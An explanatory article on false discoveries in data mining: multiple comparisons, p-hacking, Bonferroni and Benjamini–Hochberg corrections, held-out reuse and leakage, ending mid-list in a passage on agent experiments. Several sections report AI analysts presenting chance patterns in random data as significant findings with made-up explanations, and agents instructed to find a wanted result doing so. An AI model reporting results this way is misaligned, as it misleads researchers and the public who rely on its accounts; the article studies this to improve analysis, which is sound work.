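# False Discoveries from Automated Data Mining by AI

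## How searching a dataset can produce a false discovery

Data mining means searching a dataset for patterns that nobody specified beforehand. Some of the patterns it finds are real, and the rest are false positives. Statisticians have warned about false positives for decades, and the warnings matter more now that language models can write and run their own analyses without waiting for a person to do the searching.

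In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski demonstrates how a false positive comes about. He simulated 100 people, each with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural measures, and generated every value at random, so that no variable was related to any other. He then gave the file to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked whether the data contained any interesting patterns.

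A few minutes later the agent reported that people with more education take part in fewer leisure activities each month, with a correlation of −0.23 and a p-value of 0.019. It added that people with no formal education reported nearly two and a half times as many activities as people with undergraduate degrees. In the agent's graph, activity rose slightly among postgraduates, against the overall trend, and the agent suggested that their schedules might be more flexible at that stage of a career.

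Kucharski asked whether the finding was robust, given how many comparisons the agent had made. The agent counted about 25 tests, corrected for them and withdrew the finding. A fresh session with the same file then produced a different set of discoveries. In that session, it reported that women had about twice as many leisure activities as men (12.4 a month against 5.8, p = 0.0001). It also reported that more screen time was associated with fewer steps among young people and more steps among people over 70. Each result came with a paragraph on why it mattered, and one paragraph included advice for public health messaging.

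### What a p-value means

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if there were no real effect and the analyst had fixed the analysis in advance. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. A test on data with no real effect will therefore pass about one time in twenty. Out of 25 such tests, slightly more than one will pass on average, so the agent was likely to find a "significant" result even if there was no real effect.

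Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), writing for the American Statistical Association, explain in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true or the probability that chance alone produced the data. A p-value of 0.019 does not mean that education has a 98% chance of affecting leisure, and in Kucharski's file that chance was zero. They also call p-values "essentially uninterpretable" when someone runs many analyses and reports only those that pass a significance threshold. Readers need to know how many analyses were run and how the analyst chose which ones to report.

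Kucharski's file is an example of null data, which are known to contain no effect because someone simulated, shuffled or randomly assigned them that way. Null data are useful for checking a method because any pattern it finds in them is a false positive.

The gap between men and women had a p-value of 0.0001, which noise should produce only about once in ten thousand tests. It would therefore survive the correction for 25 tests that ruled out the education finding. The first session had searched the same file and named the education link as its strongest finding, so the two sessions cannot have made the same comparisons in the same way. The file may have contained a rare fluke, or the second session may have used a test that suited the data badly.

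Exploring data means looking for whatever is there, while testing a hypothesis means stating one hypothesis and one analysis, then checking them on data that played no part in suggesting them. A p-value keeps its ordinary meaning only in that kind of test. Kucharski had asked for exploration. The agent described its first answer as "an exploratory analysis", but then called the trend statistically significant, as though it had tested a hypothesis.

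### Many tests

The simplest source of false discoveries is the number of tests, as a study of star signs illustrates. Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006), in *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, randomly split the records of 10.7 million adults in Ontario into two halves. In one half, they examined the 223 most common diagnoses behind urgent hospital admissions. For each, they found the star sign with the highest admission rate and tested whether that rate was significantly higher than the rate for everyone else.

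For 72 of the 223 diagnoses, the sign with the highest admission rate had a significantly higher rate than the rest. Scorpios, for instance, had an 80% higher risk of admission for lymphoid leukaemia. Nearly a third of the diagnoses gave a significant result, far more than the one in twenty expected by chance, because the sign was picked before the test was run. Each published test counted as one comparison, but picking the highest sign had already involved comparing all twelve.

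The researchers then tested two diagnoses for each sign, 24 in all, on the other half of the records. This was held-out data, which they had kept out of the search and used only to test its findings. Twenty-two of the 24 associations failed. The two that passed linked Leo with gastrointestinal bleeding and Sagittarius with fractures of the upper arm, but neither remained significant after a correction for running 24 tests. The researchers calculated that 24 tests have a 71% chance of yielding at least one significant result even when no real associations exist.

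### Forking paths, p-hacking and HARKing

The same problem can arise when an analyst runs only one test. Every analysis follows a specification, which is a complete set of choices about the outcome, predictor, sample, control variables, model and test. Usually many specifications are defensible. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains that when an analyst chooses one based on what the data show, different data could have led to a different choice.

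Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. Finding the expected pattern only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would finding it only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher can also choose how to treat independents, or where to divide a seven-point scale of party loyalty. Someone who looks at the data, makes sensible choices and runs one test can honestly say that they didn't try many tests in search of a significant result. The p-value is still wrong, because it assumes they would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

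P-hacking, the more deliberate version, means trying specifications until one gives a wanted result and reporting that one. To show how easy this is, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) sought evidence for an impossible effect in *False-Positive Psychology*. In their experiment, 20 students heard either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental tune. Going by their birth dates, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

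Everything in that report was true, but it left out that the study had involved 34 students and three songs, that the researchers had checked the results after every ten or so participants with no stopping point fixed in advance, and that they had collected about a dozen measures. One of those measures, the age of each student's father, served as a control variable, and without it the p-value was 0.33.

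An analyst can also select the hypothesis after seeing the results. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting such a hypothesis as if it had come first. The psychologist Norbert Kerr defined the term in *HARKing* (1998). He suspected that the practice's costs exceed its benefits, but treated that as an open question. A later paper, *The Costs of HARKing*, compares the practice to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the holes and then shows them to friends as proof of his aim. Thinking of a hypothesis late does no harm by itself, but claiming that it came first misleads the reader.

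### Data artifacts and leakage

Some false discoveries come from data artifacts rather than chance. A data artifact is a pattern created by how people collected, labelled or processed the data, not by the thing they were studying.

The company MaxMind matches IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, to places on a map. When it could tell only that an address was somewhere in the United States, it assigned the address to rounded coordinates near the middle of the country. That point was in the front yard of a farmhouse near Potwin, Kansas, according to *How a quiet US home wound up with 600 million IP addresses* (Andrews, 2016). A blogger used the company's 2011 data to draw a heat map of American internet use, which showed more use in Potwin than in New York City. Police officers also kept coming to the farmhouse to look for stolen vehicles and runaway children.

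Testing on held-out data would not have exposed this artifact. If MaxMind's addresses were split at random, both halves would show the same enormous spike in Kansas, with a very small p-value. More data would have made the spike look more certain. An analyst can recognize such an artifact by knowing how the data were produced, but that information is often missing from the file.

In predictive models, false discoveries can come from leakage, in which a model is trained on information it should not have during testing. This makes the model look more accurate than it is. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that relies on machine learning, gives the example of a prominent model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. A doctor assessing a new patient would not have that clue, and a patient who takes the drugs has usually been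 diagnosed already. A sepsis prediction tool that the American company Epic released to hospitals nationwide used antibiotics as an input in much the same way.

Such errors are common. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) compiled surveys from 17 fields that found 329 papers affected by leakage. By May 2024, their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They also re-examined papers on predicting civil wars that claimed complex machine learning far outperforms older statistical models. All of those claims failed because of leakage, and reading the papers would not have revealed any of the errors.

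### What AI changes

In Kucharski's demonstration, Claude Code acted as an AI analyst, a language-model agent that writes and runs code to answer a question from a dataset. An AI research system is a set of agents that chooses hypotheses, runs analyses or experiments, and writes the report, so a person may see nothing until the report is finished.

Searching a dataset for a publishable result could produce false discoveries before AI, but Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents make the search easier. Human time and expertise used to limit how many plausible analyses anyone could produce. An agent can run each additional analysis with almost no effort, so it can try many specifications until something looks publishable. Fa and Culjak contrast this with software, where an agent also makes many attempts but each one either passes its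 tests or fails. A dataset offers no such check, so running more analyses on it mostly produces more plausible stories.

In a test on data from a large American health survey, one agent had instructions to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and another to find no link. Both had to stick to defensible choices, and both succeeded. The first agent found that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second found an effect indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.855). The results are closer than the p-values make them look. On the same scale, the second agent's margin of error runs from about −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. That estimate is also a tiny change on a questionnaire with a maximum score of 27.

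Social scientists' use of these tools varies by field. In a survey by Anthropic, 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists used a coding agent more than once a week, compared with 6% of public health researchers. The number of papers based on public datasets is also growing. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* reports that, of 28 depression studies based on the survey that Fa and Culjak used, 24 date from 2023 or 2024.

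Every result now also comes with a fluent explanation, which may have no basis in the data. In a second demonstration in *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, Kucharski labelled 2,000 survey responses "UK", labelled a copy of them "US", and shuffled the two sets together. Microsoft's Copilot described how the two countries differed in tone, intensity and wording. Given the same set of career aspirations under five country names, it reported that Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts.

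National stereotypes can't fully explain the differences Copilot reported between countries. Frailey (2026) replaced the country names with neutral labels such as "country one" and expected the differences to disappear, but Copilot still reported some. Kucharski notes that certain "thinking" models detect the duplication, usually by running code that counts the responses. This works when the copies are exact, but similarity between real groups would be harder to detect because their responses would be worded differently.

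AI analysts can still be useful. The British innovation charity Nesta tested coding agents on its own past projects, and every run turned messy administrative spreadsheets into consistent data. That task was well defined, and its result could be checked. Nesta worries about confident wrong answers on other tasks, which take longer to check when the team has not spent time working on the problem. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* also warns that users find it hard to spot when an agent's conclusions are too optimistic.

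Exploration is still worth doing, whether by people or machines. Simmons and colleagues say that all researchers should engage in it, provided they report it as exploration or follow it with an exact replication. For example, *Exploratory Statistical Analyses of Clinical and Biochemical Factors for Differentiated Thyroid Cancer*, a study of patients in Romania, reports that 70 of its 195 tests remained significant after a correction, and it presents its findings mainly as leads for later research. Fa and Culjak likewise want whatever an agent finds in existing data to be treated as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

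Several kinds of evidence help show how often AI searches go wrong in practice, but each has limits. Experiments on null data, which contain no real effect, can measure how often an AI analyst reports one anyway, although simulated data may lack the faults of real data. Giving many AI analysts the same real question shows how much the answer depends on their choices, but not which answer is correct. Auditors of AI research systems can compare a finished paper with the execution log, which records all the code an agent ran and the results it obtained, and so find selection that the paper doesn't reveal. Counts of published papers show how much is being produced, but not which findings are false. Re-analysing a single famous result can show exactly what went wrong, but only in that case. The most decisive check is usually a new observation of the thing itself, which is slow and expensive, so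 few claims get one.

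## The mathematics of many tests, adaptive choices and systematic error

### From one test to many

A single test at the 0.05 threshold seldom produces a false positive, but a long series of tests almost always produces one. Call the threshold α and the number of tests m. If no real effect exists, each test has a probability of 1 − α of correctly finding nothing. When the tests are independent, all m of them find nothing with probability (1 − α)^m, so the probability of at least one false positive is

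1 − (1 − α)^m

With α at 0.05, that comes to 64% for 20 tests and 99.4% for 100. The same formula gives the 71% that Austin and colleagues reported for their 24 star-sign tests. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate, where the family is all the tests in the search.

Tests on a single dataset usually overlap. Comparing income with health and then education with health partly repeats the same test, because income and education are related. Overlap tends to bring the family-wise error rate below the formula's value, but it doesn't change the average number of false positives, which is mα. At α = 0.05, that is five in every 100 tests of effects that do not exist.

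The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold, α, by the number of tests, m. It works because the chance that at least one of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. If each test has a chance of α/m of giving a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore at most α, whether or not the tests overlap. For the 25 tests in Kucharski's demonstration, the corrected threshold is 0.05/25 = 0.002. The education finding has a p-value of 0.019, well above that threshold, so it is not significant after the correction.

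Bonferroni guards against even one false positive, which is more than many searches need. A laboratory with fifty leads to follow up can live with two or three bad ones. The false discovery rate (FDR) suits that situation better, since it is the expected share of false positives among the reported discoveries. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that keeps the FDR at or below a chosen level α:

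1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k its own limit, k × α/m.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than its limit.
4. Report that result and every result ranked above it in the list, including any that missed their own limits.

Here is the procedure at 5% on ten p-values, next to the two alternatives.

| Rank | p-value | Significant at 0.05 | Passes Bonferroni (0.005) | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Reported by Benjamini–Hochberg |
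|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | yes | yes | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | yes | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | yes | no | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | yes | no | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.021 | yes | no | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.04 | yes | no | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.08 | no | no | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.2 | no | no | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.5 | no | no | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.9 | no | no | 0.050 | no |

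An uncorrected search reports six discoveries, Bonferroni two and Benjamini–Hochberg five. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves out the sixth because including it would raise the estimated share of false discoveries too far. If none of the ten effects were real, a cutoff of 0.021 would let through 10 × 0.021 = 0.21 false positives on average. Five results are at or below that cutoff, so the estimated false share is 0.21/5, or about 4%. Raising the cutoff to 0.04 to include the sixth result would increase the estimate to 0.4/6, or nearly 7%.

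The 5% false discovery rate (FDR) is an average over many searches, so more than 5% of the discoveries in any one list may be false. The guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or correlated only in certain ways. When the data contain no real effects, every discovery is false, so the procedure can hold the rate to 5% only by reporting nothing in at least 95% of searches. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, point out that when real effects are few, controlling the FDR comes close to controlling the family-wise error rate.

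Both corrections need a complete list of the tests run. An analyst who drops the four weakest results from the table and runs Benjamini–Hochberg on the other six gets six discoveries, because the limit for the sixth rises to 0.05. Both corrections also need testing to have ended, so an agent that keeps testing needs methods built for tests that arrive one at a time.

### How many of the findings are real

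The share of significant results that are real depends heavily on how many real effects there were to find.

Suppose a search tests 10,000 candidate links, of which 100 are real, and each test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real link. The search finds 80 of the real links. At a 5% significance threshold, it also reports 495 of the 9,900 links that don't exist. So 86% of its 575 findings are false, even though the analyst ran every test correctly.

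Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this reasoning to published research as a whole. He wrote R for the ratio of real to unreal relationships among those a field tests, and 1 − β for power. The share of significant findings that are true is then

(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

A significant result multiplies the prior odds, R, that an effect is real by power divided by α, which is 0.8/0.05 = 16 here. The finding is therefore more likely true than false only if power times R exceeds α. Odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, the same ratio as 80 true findings to 495 false ones. If the odds start even, they rise to 16 to 1, and the ordinary threshold works well.

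Ioannidis then added bias, which he defined as the proportion of analyses that would otherwise have found nothing but are reported as findings because of flexible analysis, selective reporting or faulty design. With a bias of 10%, the search above reports 82 real links and about 1,436 false ones, so 95% of its findings are false. Having many teams work on one question has a similar effect, because the chance that at least one of them gets a false positive follows the formula for many tests.

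His example was a search through 100,000 genetic variants for links to schizophrenia, with about ten real links and 60% power. A link with a p-value just below 0.05 is then about twelve times more likely to be real than it was before the study, but that probability is still only about 0.12%. He remarked that the makers of commercial data-mining packages were proud of how readily their software produced significant results.

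The title of Ioannidis's essay overstates its argument. The formula is sound, but the conclusion about most research depends on values of R, power and bias that he assumed for each kind of study and did not measure. Under the same assumptions, a positive result from a good randomized trial is true about 85% of the time if the hypothesis had an even chance of being true beforehand. The argument is strongest for data mining, because an analyst who tests everything in a file tests many pairs of variables that nobody had any reason to connect.

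### How genetics changed its threshold

In *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases* (1996), Risch and Merikangas proposed testing every human gene for links to a disease, before the technology to do so existed. They assumed 100,000 genes, each with five variable sites and two versions of each site, which makes a million tests. A Bonferroni correction then gives a significance threshold of 0.05/1,000,000 = 5 × 10^-8 for each test.

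Humans turned out to have far fewer genes, but later work arrived at nearly the same threshold by other methods. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so tests of nearby variants are not independent. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* scaled up an estimate of 150 independent tests per 500,000 letters of DNA to between 900,000 and a million for the whole genome. Dudbridge and Gusnanto instead took genetic data from 2,989 British people, labelled a random half of them "cases", tested every variant and recorded the smallest p-value. They repeated this 10,000 times. Because the labels were random, any association was due to chance, so the distribution of the smallest p-values showed how strict a threshold had to be for a false association to pass it in only 5% of the repeats. Extended to all the variation in the genome, their threshold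 was 7.2 × 10^-8.

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a large British group, reasoned from base rates. It assumed that the genome has a million independent regions, that ten of them contain a gene for the disease, and that the study has 50% power. Passing a significance threshold of 5 × 10^-7 then multiplies the odds that an association is real by a million, from 1 in 100,000 to 10 to 1 in favour. Correcting for the number of tests and reasoning from the base rate give similar thresholds, because each candidate in a long list with few real effects is unlikely to be real.

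Dudbridge and Gusnanto imagine a researcher who picks one genetic variant at random, tests it for association with a disease and gets p = 0.05. With only one test, there are no multiple tests to correct for, yet it would be absurd to conclude that the variant affects the disease. They argue that the threshold should reflect the size of the whole genome even when a study tests only part of it. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that runs one test on a pair of columns it picked out of thousands.

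Before whole-genome searches became affordable, researchers chose "candidate genes" on biological grounds and tested them at ordinary thresholds in small samples. By 2013 they had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, and few groups agreed. Of 26 genes put through a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, seven still looked significant.

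*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019), a study led by Richard Border, retested the 18 genes most often studied for depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people and analyses fixed in advance. It found no clear evidence that any of them was linked to depression. As a group, the 18 were no more closely linked to depression than other genes were. The researchers concluded that the earlier associations were probably false positives, and showed that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain why their results differed from the earlier ones.

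Depression does run in families for genetic reasons. Matthew Keller, the senior researcher, explains in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that very many variants contribute and that each has a minuscule effect. Biological theory had seemed to make the candidate genes likely enough to justify a significance threshold of 0.05. Dudbridge and Gusnanto consider that threshold justified only when the odds against a real association are between even and about 10 to 1, and the odds against the candidate genes were evidently much higher.

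The strict threshold has been much more reliable. Dudbridge and Gusnanto wrote in 2008 that they knew of no reported association with a p-value below 5 × 10^-8 that had turned out to be false.

### What correction costs

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman objected to all such corrections in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He argued that reducing false positives means missing more effects. He also argued that routine correction treats chance as the default explanation for whatever appears in the data, even though scientists study nature, which follows laws, rather than random numbers. In his view, scientists should be willing to pursue leads that may prove wrong and shouldn't penalize themselves for looking.

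The drawback he described is real and can be very large. In the earlier search of 10,000 links, Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.000005, which removes practically all of the 495 false findings. If the 100 real links are equally strong, it also cuts the chance of detecting each one from 80% to about 4%, so the search finds about four of them instead of 80. Benjamini–Hochberg finds about eleven real links, with fewer than one false finding on average.

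Some of the statistical power lost to Bonferroni correction can be kept, because the correction is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* calls the standard genome-wide threshold overly conservative in many cases. The study's 7.5 million variants amounted to about 432,000 independent tests, which allowed a threshold of 1.2 × 10^-7, more than twice the usual one.

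A larger sample recovers the rest of the lost power. Keeping 80% power while tightening the significance threshold from 0.05 to 5 × 10^-8 takes only about five times as many people, because chance deviations quickly become rarer as they get larger. Geneticists reached the necessary numbers by pooling their samples.

Rothman's premise also suits some datasets better than others. A researcher who compares six exposures, each chosen for a good reason, can expect several to matter. When 99% of the candidate links in a dataset do not exist, chance is the right default explanation for almost all of them. The candidate-gene studies seemed to resemble the first case but turned out to be closer to the second.

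His advice about leads works well if someone follows them up. Suppose all 575 findings from the uncorrected search are tested again, at 0.05, in a fresh sample of the same size. About 64 real links and 25 false ones pass, which cuts the false share from 86% to 28%. That is a much better result than Bonferroni's four, although it takes twice the data. The problem arises when someone reports the 575 leads as findings without testing them in a second sample.

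Gelman co-wrote a paper entitled *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, then noted in *In one of life’s horrible ironies* (2014) that he was now spending lots of time worrying about them. The two positions are compatible. The earlier paper recommended a model that estimates all the comparisons together and pulls extreme results toward the average, which requires the analyst to include every comparison. He later worried about comparisons that nobody had listed.

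### When nobody knows the number of tests

Every correction described so far assumes that m is known. Gelman and Loken argue that in ordinary research it usually isn't, even to the person who did the analysis. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the analyst's choices about exclusions, categories, control variables and comparisons. An analyst can fix φ in advance, or can try many versions of it, which is p-hacking. T(y; φ(y)) falls between these two cases, as a single test whose choices depend on the data.

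Gelman and Loken think that most researchers work in this last way. It can distort a p-value even in a simple case. For example, an analyst might plot a treatment's results for men and for women, in groups of equal size, and then test only the group with the larger difference. The analyst calculates one p-value, but on null data it will be significant whenever either group's would have been, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. We know that the correct m here is two because the analyst's rule is simple enough to write down. For a real analysis, with a dozen such decisions made by judgement, nobody can write down the rule, so the correct m is unknown.

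Two studies from 2013 show how much room researchers have to choose how they analyse their data. The psychologists Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility, which they defined as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, were three times as likely to wear red or pink as women on all other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied fertility and voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, left out the remaining days, and reported opposite effects for single and married women. Both studies reported statistically significant results, and neither had publicly fixed its rules in advance. Gelman and Loken note that a pattern in pink alone, or in red alone, would have fitted the clothing theory just as well.

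They consider the defence that a paper ought to report what the researchers found, not just what they expected to find. They accept this, but point out that the p-value then loses its meaning. The pattern may still be worth reporting as an observation.

Gelman (2016) argued in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, a reply to the American Statistical Association, that disclosing every analysis is not enough. The error rate also depends on which analyses a person would have run on different data, and usually nobody can check that. With an AI analyst, anyone can shuffle the data, rerun the same agent many times with no memory of earlier attempts, and count how often it reports a discovery. This measures the error rate of the whole procedure, including the agent's choices, even if the number of tests, m, is unknown.

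### How a held-out set wears out

Held-out data also protect against false discoveries when m is unknown, but the protection weakens once the analyst uses the result of one test on them to decide what to try next.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated records in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Each record had 10,000 random variables and a label of +1 or −1 assigned by chance, so no method could predict the labels with a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst had 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 held out, and followed a procedure that looks careful. The analyst checked each variable's correlation with the label in both sets and kept the variable only if the two correlations had the same sign and each was at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then predicted each label by a vote of the remaining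 variables and measured the accuracy of the vote on the held-out set.

With 500 variables voting, measured accuracy was over 63% on both the training data and the held-out data, but about 50% on fresh data.

By luck alone, about 5% of random variables pass the double check, or roughly 500 out of 10,000. A typical variable that passes has a correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels, which is too weak to notice. But the analyst kept only variables that favor the correct label on those particular records, so their tiny advantages add up. Together, the 500 variables' votes favor the correct label by about 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22 (the square root of 500). That advantage is a third of a standard deviation, enough to make the combined vote correct on 63% of the records. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation, which splits the same data repeatedly in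 different ways, would not have solved the problem.

They also give a limit on how fast the protection can fade. Suppose a held-out set has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading an analyst about any hypothesis chosen without looking at it. Each yes-or-no answer can at most double the number of hypotheses the analyst might test next. After ten answers, the guaranteed limit on the chance of being misled has risen to about one in a thousand, and after twenty there is no guarantee. This is the worst case, and many analysts who reuse a held-out set will lose less protection. Still, an agent that checks its score on the held-out data after every change can get twenty answers in an afternoon.

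Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the held-out value is close to it. If they differ, it returns the held-out value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as only a limited number of them expose a disagreement.

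In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy. In a second simulation, where 20 variables carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues ran both simulations with looser settings than their proof requires, so the results show the algorithm working on two simple problems but do not test the formal guarantee.

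### Errors that more data makes worse

All of these methods deal with chance errors, which shrink as data accumulate, but data artifacts persist. Suppose a hospital has two scanners, one of which reads slightly high, and patients with a certain disease go to that one more often than healthy people do. Comparing the two groups then shows a difference of, say, 0.02 standard deviations that has nothing to do with the disease.

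With n people in each group, and measuring in standard deviations, the average of each group has a variance of 1/n. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/n, and so a standard error of √(2/n). The test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = 0.02 / √(2/n) = 0.02 × √(n/2)

At n = 100, z is 0.14, which is far too small to detect. At n = 20,000 it reaches 2, which is just significant at 0.05. At n = 1,000,000 it is 14, with a p-value of about 2 × 10^-45. The scanner's error is the same in all three cases, but z grows because a larger sample reduces the noise that hid the error.

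Corrections for many tests cannot filter out this artifact. It passes the genome-wide threshold at about 150,000 people per group, and at a million it would survive a Bonferroni correction for more tests than anyone could run. It would also be at the top of the list under Benjamini–Hochberg. Like the false spike in Kansas, it survives a random split, with an average z of 10 in each half. The 95% confidence interval, from about 0.017 to 0.023, is a precise estimate of the scanner's calibration error.

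Ioannidis imagines a field in which researchers have studied 60 nutrients and linked each one to a 20% to 40% higher risk of a certain tumour, although none of them has any effect. The published results would then accurately measure the field's bias. He suggests that very large and very significant effects should make researchers ask what went wrong.

That suspicion can go too far, since many genetic associations with very small p-values are real. To distinguish these from errors, the Wellcome Trust consortium followed up a region only if several neighbouring variants showed an association. A fault in reading one variant would usually not affect the others, while a real association tends to show up in several neighbouring variants because people inherit them together.

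### Leakage

Leakage causes the same kind of systematic error in a model's measured accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan sort it into three broad types. In the first, the training and test data are not properly separate. In the second, the model uses variables it should not have, such as a stand-in for the outcome. In the third, the test data do not represent the population the claim is about.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), the journal version of their survey, counted 294 affected papers, slightly fewer than the earlier version. One review on their online list found errors in 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions, and another found errors in 3 of 15 medical papers. These counts are weak evidence of how common leakage is in science overall, because a field joins the list only after someone has looked for errors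 there and found them.

In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) screened 95 articles on detecting schizophrenia from EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. About 65% had leakage. The median best reported accuracy was 97% in articles with leakage and 86% in those without.

The most common fault was in how researchers divided the recordings. They cut each person's EEG into pieces a few seconds long and split the pieces at random, so pieces from the same person landed in both the training and the test data. A model can then score well by recognizing the person. Racz and Csukly ran the analysis with and without this overlap on three public datasets. On the smallest, with 28 people, a standard model reached 97% accuracy with the overlap and 65% without it. A recent model pre-trained on large amounts of EEG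 data fell from 98% to 73% on the same recordings.

Cutting the recordings of those 28 people into ten-second pieces yields about 2,000 samples. The usual formula gives an accuracy of 97% on 2,000 samples a margin of error below one percentage point. Longer recordings would narrow that margin but would not reduce the 32-point error. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes the same pattern in a dataset of brain scans, where accuracy was 94% when slices of one person's scan could appear in both the training and test sets, and 66% when they could not.

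Some leakage behaves like chance. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports controlled comparisons on 2,047 datasets, measuring performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Training a model from ten random starting points and reporting the best run raised the AUC by 0.045 on average. This gain came from selecting among lucky results, and it disappeared once datasets reached 5,000 records. The textbook example of leakage, rescaling the variables with averages taken from the whole dataset, made almost no difference at any dataset size.

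Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, also found that rescaling had almost no effect, while procedures that expose the outcomes of the test records had a clear one. In one experiment, Sharma invented a variable made of random categories and replaced each category with the average outcome of its members, including test records. When a category had about two members, a test record's own outcome supplied roughly half of that average, and this meaningless variable raised the AUC by nearly 6 points out of 100. With 50 members per category, the gain was 0.6 points. More data reduces this false gain only if it adds members to the existing categories. If the categories are patients or postcodes, a larger dataset often adds more categories without adding members to each.

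The gains in these two benchmarks are much smaller than the errors in the EEG studies, probably because the benchmarks treat the rows in most of their datasets as unrelated. Real records often come from the same person, place or period. When Roth examined 14 datasets with genuine dates, splitting the records at random gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average than training on earlier records and testing on later ones. A random split of any size cannot reveal that error, because the model trains on records from the same period it is tested on.

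## Experiments in which AI analysts work on data with no effect, or a known one

To measure how often an AI analyst is wrong, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They can use null data, for instance by randomly marking some real records as "treated" when no treatment was given. They can also add an effect of a chosen size to the data, or use questions that experts have already answered. They can then compare the analyst's error rate with the rate expected from the method, which for null data is 5% false positives at the usual threshold.

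### Revising an analysis after seeing the result

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured what happens when an agent keeps revising one analysis. They took real records of racing drivers, classified advertisements, books on Amazon and users of a beer-review site, and assigned each driver, advertisement, book or user with equal probability to a control group or to a treatment that had no effect. Eleven language models, mostly open-weight, each analysed 240 of these experiments.

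The agents could choose only which facts about the past to adjust for. Some beer reviewers, for example, post far more ratings than others, and adjusting for their earlier activity removes noise from the comparison. The agents could not change the outcome or drop inconvenient records. According to the prompt, a product team believed the treatment worked and wanted to know whether the effect was significant. Each agent had ten rounds to propose adjustments, and after each round it saw the estimate, confidence interval and p-value for everything it had tried. At the end it could report any of these results.

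Across all eleven models, 11.1% of reported results were false positives, with individual models ranging from 9.6% to 12.5%. Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive in 40% of experiments. The actual rate was much lower because all ten analyses compared the same units on the same outcome, so their results tended to agree.

Each agent chose its first analysis before seeing any results, and those first analyses already had a false-positive rate of 7.5%. Revision therefore added 3.6 percentage points, less than the comparison with 5% suggests. The first analyses may have exceeded 5% because of bad luck in the random assignments. If the true rate is 5%, the rate measured in 240 experiments has a standard error of 1.4 points, and pooling eleven models barely reduces that error if they all analysed the same assignments.

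### Lock Before Reveal

He and colleagues also tested a rule they call Lock Before Reveal, under which an agent may learn from the results but may not use them to choose how to analyse the data they came from. They split each experiment into ten batches and repeated four steps:

1. The agent proposes an adjustment for the next batch, knowing only the results of earlier batches.
2. The system fits its prediction models to the earlier data and locks the whole analysis.
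3. The system reveals the new batch, scores each unit with the locked analysis and stores the scores permanently.
4. The agent sees the results and may revise its adjustment, but only for later batches.

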